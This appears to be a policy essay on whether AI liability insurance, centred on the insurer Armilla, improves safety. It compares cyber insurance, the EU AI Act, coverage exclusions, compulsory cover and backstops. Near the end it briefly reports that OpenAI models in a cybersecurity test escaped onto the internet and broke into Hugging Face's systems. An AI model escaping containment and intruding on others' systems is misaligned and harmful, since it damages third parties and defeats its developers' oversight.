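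Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that cyber insurance did little to make computers more secure. They begin with a 2002 California law that required companies to report breaches of personal data. Customers who learned of the breaches sued, and insurers began to sell cover for the legal costs. By 2012 the Department of Homeland Security was convening experts to help the market grow, hoping that insurers would reward good security as fire insurers rewarded sprinklers.

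Most cyber insurers relied on questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company could truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and still have old accounts without it. Insurers couldn't distinguish careful customers from careless ones by their answers, so most set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that spent more on security usually paid the same premium as before.

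Armilla tests the system, a step these insurers mostly skipped, but testing costs money and annoys customers. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and clients to press AI insurers to keep their checks light, as they did in cyber insurance. Lukasz Szpruch of the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute similarly told the techUK panel that organisations often chose the insurer that examined them least. If a rival offers a company comparable cover at the same price after a ten-minute form, Armilla's assessment becomes a reason to buy elsewhere. Szpruch also warned that, without rigorous standards, the firms that test AI will compete on price and their work will become box-ticking.

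A liability insurer can also cut its losses by making the customer harder to sue. Szpruch said that cyber insurers often sent lawyers to an incident before technical staff. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, those lawyers sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the record helped plaintiffs. Leaving out such records could reduce the damages but make both the company and its insurer less able to prevent the next breach. AI liability policies also pay for legal defence, so the insurers that sell them have the same incentive.

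Some readings of the record are more favorable. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that insurers now agree on requiring certain controls and have begun to scan customers' systems continuously. Szpruch said the most advanced cyber insurers had essentially become cybersecurity companies. But the improvement was slow. Congress did not pass a broad law on reporting cyber incidents until 2022, two decades after California's law, and CSIS says the insurance market matured without ever developing a way to verify customers' controls.

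AI risk differs from cyber risk in a way that favours Armilla, because many AI failures are accidents, with no attacker changing tactics to defeat the safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff grant that this could make AI failures easier to predict, but only in narrow uses where the technology has run for some time. They give performance guarantees as an example. Their critique is therefore a limited objection to Armilla's warranty and a much stronger one to the claim that broad liability insurance will make AI safer.

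### When insurance reduces harm

Trout's 2025 paper is the fullest reply to this critique. Trout has a stake in the subject through AIUC, which would benefit from wider use of AI insurance. Trout states in the paper that AIUC did not fund the research, and thanks Dattani, Dawson and Schwarcz for their help.

Trout's paper concerns companies that develop the most capable AI models. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates, which is possible only where companies were taking too little care to begin with. One common reason they do so is that a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the full damages a court might order, so the prospect of paying them does not fully deter it.

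A start-up with $1 million in assets might have a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, but the start-up can lose only its $1 million, so its own expected loss is $10,000. Halving the risk would reduce that loss by $5,000. If the start-up had to insure the full $20 million at an accurate price, halving the risk would save it $100,000 a year, ignoring the insurer's expenses. With cover of US$5 million, Armilla's limit per model, the saving would be $25,000. Such a start-up has little reason to buy the insurance voluntarily, which is why Trout favours making some cover compulsory.

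Trout accepts that insurers will find it hard to price each AI company's risk, but thinks they can still help by requiring safeguards. They can do this without knowing exactly how much each safeguard reduces risk, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. An AI insurer might insist on protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material that a model reads. Trout's argument answers the objection about crude premiums, but only partly answers Schwarcz and Wolff's other complaint, that experts do not yet agree on which AI safeguards work.

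Crude premiums can also affect how much risky activity companies undertake. The hypothetical chatbot in the pricing section had 100,000 conversations a year and an expected loss of $10,000, or ten cents per conversation. If the insurer charges every customer ten cents per conversation, a company gains nothing by making its chatbot more accurate. But its premium doubles if its conversations double, so it has a reason to keep the chatbot away from questions where it adds little value.

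This argument is in tension with Ramakrishnan's hope that insurance will speed up adoption. Premiums may restrain companies that would otherwise ignore the risk, but coverage also encourages cautious companies to adopt AI, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

Trout argues that crude pricing can at least keep insurers in business, noting that American cyber insurers spent only 32.4% of their premiums on claims in 2017, despite two large cyberattacks that year, WannaCry and NotPetya. Losses then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, while Schwarcz and Wolff treat the surge in ransomware claims, which they date to 2019 and 2020, as proof of how little insurers understood. Shostack + Friends' *AI Insurance Won't Save You* says that insurers have consistently mispriced cyber cover. The dispute has limited bearing on safety, because an insurer can make a profit even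 if its customers' security doesn't improve.

Trout's framework is also less favourable to Armilla than to AI insurance in general. Trout sees the most potential for insurance in rare disasters that cost more than $100 million and harm people who are not the company's customers. Armilla's largest policy covers US$25 million, well below that threshold. Trout sees much less potential in small, frequent product accidents, because unhappy customers already punish the seller. One example Trout gives is a consumer who suffers minor harm after taking a model's faulty advice, which is close to what happened in the Air Canada case.

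The studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews show the same pattern. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution helped a little at best and sometimes made matters worse, but insurance against large oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm.

Trout does find a clear role for insurers in helping sellers of ordinary products prove their quality. Buyers have reason to believe an insurer that will lose money if its assessment is wrong. For the vendor facing $40,000 of safety work, a warranty that persuades one hesitant hospital to sign could matter far more than $10,000 off the premium.

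## How insurance would work alongside regulation

The argument's third premise, that insurance complements regulation, could mean that insurance replaces government rules, fills in until they exist, or helps to enforce them and rewards companies that exceed them. Armilla does not claim in its statements that insurance can replace rules, but the statements support both of the other readings. They come from Dawson, Wahl and unsigned company articles, not from Ramakrishnan.

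Dawson and Wahl describe insurance as a stopgap, writing that "in the meantime" the market is building its own ways to hold companies to account. Armilla AI's *From Paper Policies to Real Oversight* (2026) implies a more lasting role for insurance: "Regulation alone will not solve AI risk."

According to Buckley, the techUK panel on which Dawson represented Armilla called the EU AI Act a "regulatory floor". Insurers would probably ask customers with high-risk systems for evidence that they comply with the Act, and might offer better terms, including lower premiums, to those that do more than it requires.

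### The EU AI Act and its missing standards

Many of those minimum requirements do not apply yet. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts CVs as a high-risk use. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In late November, Uuk (2026) confirmed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the 2027 date still stood for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out.

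When the techUK panel met in February, the rules were less than six months away. They have since been delayed, and the law will not require a recruitment firm to prove compliance for another year. An insurer can still ask for that proof now. The claim that insurance can fill in for regulation is most convincing here, although the insurer has to decide for itself what compliance means.

Technical standards should have settled that question. The Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it meets a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. That standard covers how a provider manages quality, so it is unlikely to satisfy Dawson, who wants evidence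 of how the system itself performs.

In June 2026 Armilla became a founding member of the Appia Foundation, an effort to write criteria that assessors can test, alongside OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Mastercard, Siemens and others. It was the first member from the insurance industry. Dawson explains that one layer of Appia's work sets out what a law or standard requires of an AI system, and the other sets out how an assessor checks it. If a law required a hiring tool to be accurate, for example, an Appia specification might list which errors to count, for which groups of applicants, and what records to keep. The employer, the regulator and the insurer could then rely on the same assessment.

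Dawson says explicitly that such assessments do not replace regulation. Meeting an Appia specification would not by itself create the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does. Some of Appia's founding members also build the models that assessors would test, which gives them a reason to prefer lenient criteria. Dawson responds that Appia's host, part of the Linux Foundation, provides for an open process that the public can scrutinise.

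*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not merely common practice, so ignoring a voluntary framework can count against a company in court. If courts came to treat Appia's specifications as reasonable practice, a company that ignored them would be easier to sue and would have more reason to buy insurance.

### Why insurance depends on liability law

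Liability insurance pays what the customer legally owes. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, made this point to the group advising California about frontier models, the most capable AI models. A company that does not expect to pay for the harm it causes has no reason to insure against it and too little reason to prevent it. Requiring the company to buy insurance would not solve this, because the premium would reflect successful claims rather than the harm caused.

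Suppose that a system causes $1 million of harm a year, but its victims recover only a tenth of that. An accurate premium, before expenses, is $100,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $200,000 a year and halves the harm would prevent $500,000 of it, but would reduce the premium by only $50,000. The company would therefore lose money by adopting the safeguard, even with perfectly priced insurance.

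People harmed by AI in the United States may well recover little compensation. Weil writes in the Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that developers are generally liable only if they skipped a well-established precaution that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the harm. Few precautions are well established for a technology this new.

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A revised directive on defective products now covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that this directive makes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable for injuries to people, even if the company was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. Most of Armilla's published examples involve lost money, so the directive adds little to the liability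 those customers would insure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

### Insurers that exclude AI

Insurers cannot help to enforce rules on companies they refuse to cover. CSIS describes most of the American market as "regulating by withdrawal". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged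 use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover if a plaintiff only alleges that AI was involved.

The exclusions go beyond general liability. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes "absolute" AI exclusions in policies that cover company directors and employment claims. Lucas (2026) found in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were also spreading through errors and omissions (E&O) policies.

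Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI do not always do so, however. AIG said it had no current plans to use the exclusion it had filed. In September, most insurers still had policies that did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

CSIS also reproduces a grid of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of policy from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, which marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Some of the risks aren't covered by any of the eight, which is more serious than the total number of exclusions. A customer needs only one policy to cover each risk, and the grid would still show 98 exclusions if exactly one policy covered each.

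CSIS argues that, for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. Its main example is the oil tanker, which needs insurance to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. A retailer, by contrast, can run an uninsured chatbot unless a business partner insists on cover. If the retailer has the money to pay its own claims, it has a good reason to be careful, so policy exclusions are more dangerous when a company is too small to pay.

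They are also good for Armilla, which sells the separate cover that companies will need if their existing policies exclude AI.

Dawson and Wahl accept that frontier labs may be able to insure themselves rather than buy outside cover. CSIS notes that OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored setting up a captive, a subsidiary that a company funds to insure its own risks. A captive can pay claims, but its parent controls it, so it is a poor substitute for an outside underwriter who can refuse the risk.

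### Three kinds of harm

A retailer's chatbot that misquotes a refund policy is the easiest case for Armilla. A court or tribunal can already hold the retailer liable, as a tribunal did with Air Canada. The retailer chose the chatbot and can change it, and the likely loss is within Armilla's limits. The Commission's examples of high-risk uses do not include retail chatbots, so most of the pressure to improve them must come from customers, lawsuits and insurers.

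Biased hiring is a harder case for insurance. Imagine that 100 employers screen applicants with the same model, and it unfairly rejects older candidates. Rejected applicants seldom learn why, so few will sue, and the premium will understate the harm for the reason Weil and Arnold give. If they do find out, the claims could arrive together. At $3 million per employer, each claim is below Armilla's limit of US$5 million per model, but the total is $300 million.

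Employers may also have less cover than they expected. Fenwick says that claims of biased hiring usually fall under employment practices insurance, even when the employer used a vendor's tool, and this is one of the lines in which insurers have introduced absolute exclusions. *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action over alleged discrimination by hiring software, may help show how much of the liability falls on the company that supplies the tool. Regulators have an advantage here because they can require the vendor to test and correct the model once for everyone, whereas insurers would have to persuade employers one at a time unless they also insured the vendor.

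In the last case, a frontier system causes US$1 billion of damage to strangers. Armilla's largest policy would pay US$25 million, or 2.5% of the damage. If one model caused all of it, the limit per model would reduce the payment to US$5 million, or 0.5%. The rest falls on the developer if it is liable and can pay. The richest developers probably could pay, since Anthropic is paying its US$1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. But a developer with US$200 million in assets and Armilla's full US$25 million could pay only US$225 million, and its victims would bear the other US$775 million.

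Some harm of this kind may occur before a model has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, and because the models were in OpenAI's own test, no business customer's premium could have reflected the risk. The European Commission was able to respond, and Uuk reports that it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents occurred and what they changed afterwards.

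### Whether premiums influence model developers

Armilla told techUK that it focuses on mid-sized and larger companies that develop or deploy complex AI. Many of them build on a foundation model that someone else trained. If Armilla charged less to cover products built on a more reliable model, these companies would be more inclined to choose that model, giving competing developers a reason to make theirs as reliable.

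Premium discounts for using safer models are likely to have little effect. A customer that pays a $40,000 premium and gets 10% off saves $4,000 a year, which may not cover the cost of switching models. CSIS adds that even large companies accept contract terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few frontier developers.

Those terms also keep much of the cost of a claim from reaching the developer. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. But OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers have comparable terms. If a customer paid OpenAI $60,000 and a fault in the model led to a $2 million claim, the insurer could recover at most 3% of it. The main exception is intellectual property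 claims against customers, which several developers promise to cover. People who have no contract with the developer can sue it for the full amount, but they still have to prove negligence.

### Compulsory insurance

Yoshua Bengio, an early backer of Armilla, has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also favours compulsory cover, because insurers would risk their own capital on their assessment of a developer. Requiring outside cover would also stop developers from relying entirely on captives.

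Insurers may not have enough capital to provide the required coverage. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that the industry does not yet have enough capacity for frontier developers. A legal minimum of $1 billion would be more than three times the coverage OpenAI reportedly obtained. A minimum of $300 million might be achievable, but it would leave 70% of the damage in the example uninsured.

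AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that investors supply some of the missing money through catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into safe assets and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose some or all of their money if a defined AI catastrophe occurred. Regulators could license only developers that hold a minimum amount of this cover.

Another proposal, described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make frontier developers share liability for one another's catastrophes. They might then form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have, and would have a reason to monitor each other. However, a careful developer would have to help pay for harm caused by a rival's carelessness.

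### Licensed verifiers

Insurers would know more about the AI systems they cover if independent verification organisations (IVOs) checked those systems. IVOs are private bodies licensed by a government. Connecticut will license up to five IVOs in a pilot that begins in July 2027, and their approval will count as evidence in civil lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire an IVO. California's SB 813, which would have let developers gain protection from liability by meeting a private body's standards, failed this session.

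Under most of these plans, the developer chooses and pays its verifier. Weil compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies' clients could shop around for a favourable rating. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that state bills ban verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Neither rule removes the incentive to please a paying client. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the IVO model, also funded the CSIS report.

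A liability shield could also work against insurance. Weil and Arnold warn that it would greatly weaken a developer's incentive to take precautions that nobody expressly requires. The shield would also reduce the claims an insurer expects to pay, so the premium would fall even if the system were no safer.

### A government backstop

For losses too large for insurers, CSIS favours the structure of the American nuclear scheme, in which the operator's own insurance pays first, the whole industry pays next, and the government pays if both run out. In a July 2026 report, AIUC and others suggest about $500 million for the first layer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. On those figures, the developer's insurance and the industry pool would each pay about half of the $1 billion in the example, and taxpayers would pay nothing.

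CSIS concedes that the comparison with nuclear power is imperfect. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known locations, while foundation models run inside millions of business processes. Lawmakers would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. A backstop can also create moral hazard, and the AIUC report warns that the federal terrorism backstop works in practice as a subsidy.

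Trout (2024) proposes that the government charge developers directly for the risk. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join a public indemnity scheme and pay a fee for each training run, based on the computing power used. The fee would apply even to a model that never left the laboratory, like those in OpenAI's test. But two developers that used the same computing power would pay the same fee, even if their safeguards were very different. Weil and Arnold consider a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. The same objection would apply equally to a private insurer trying to price a frontier model.
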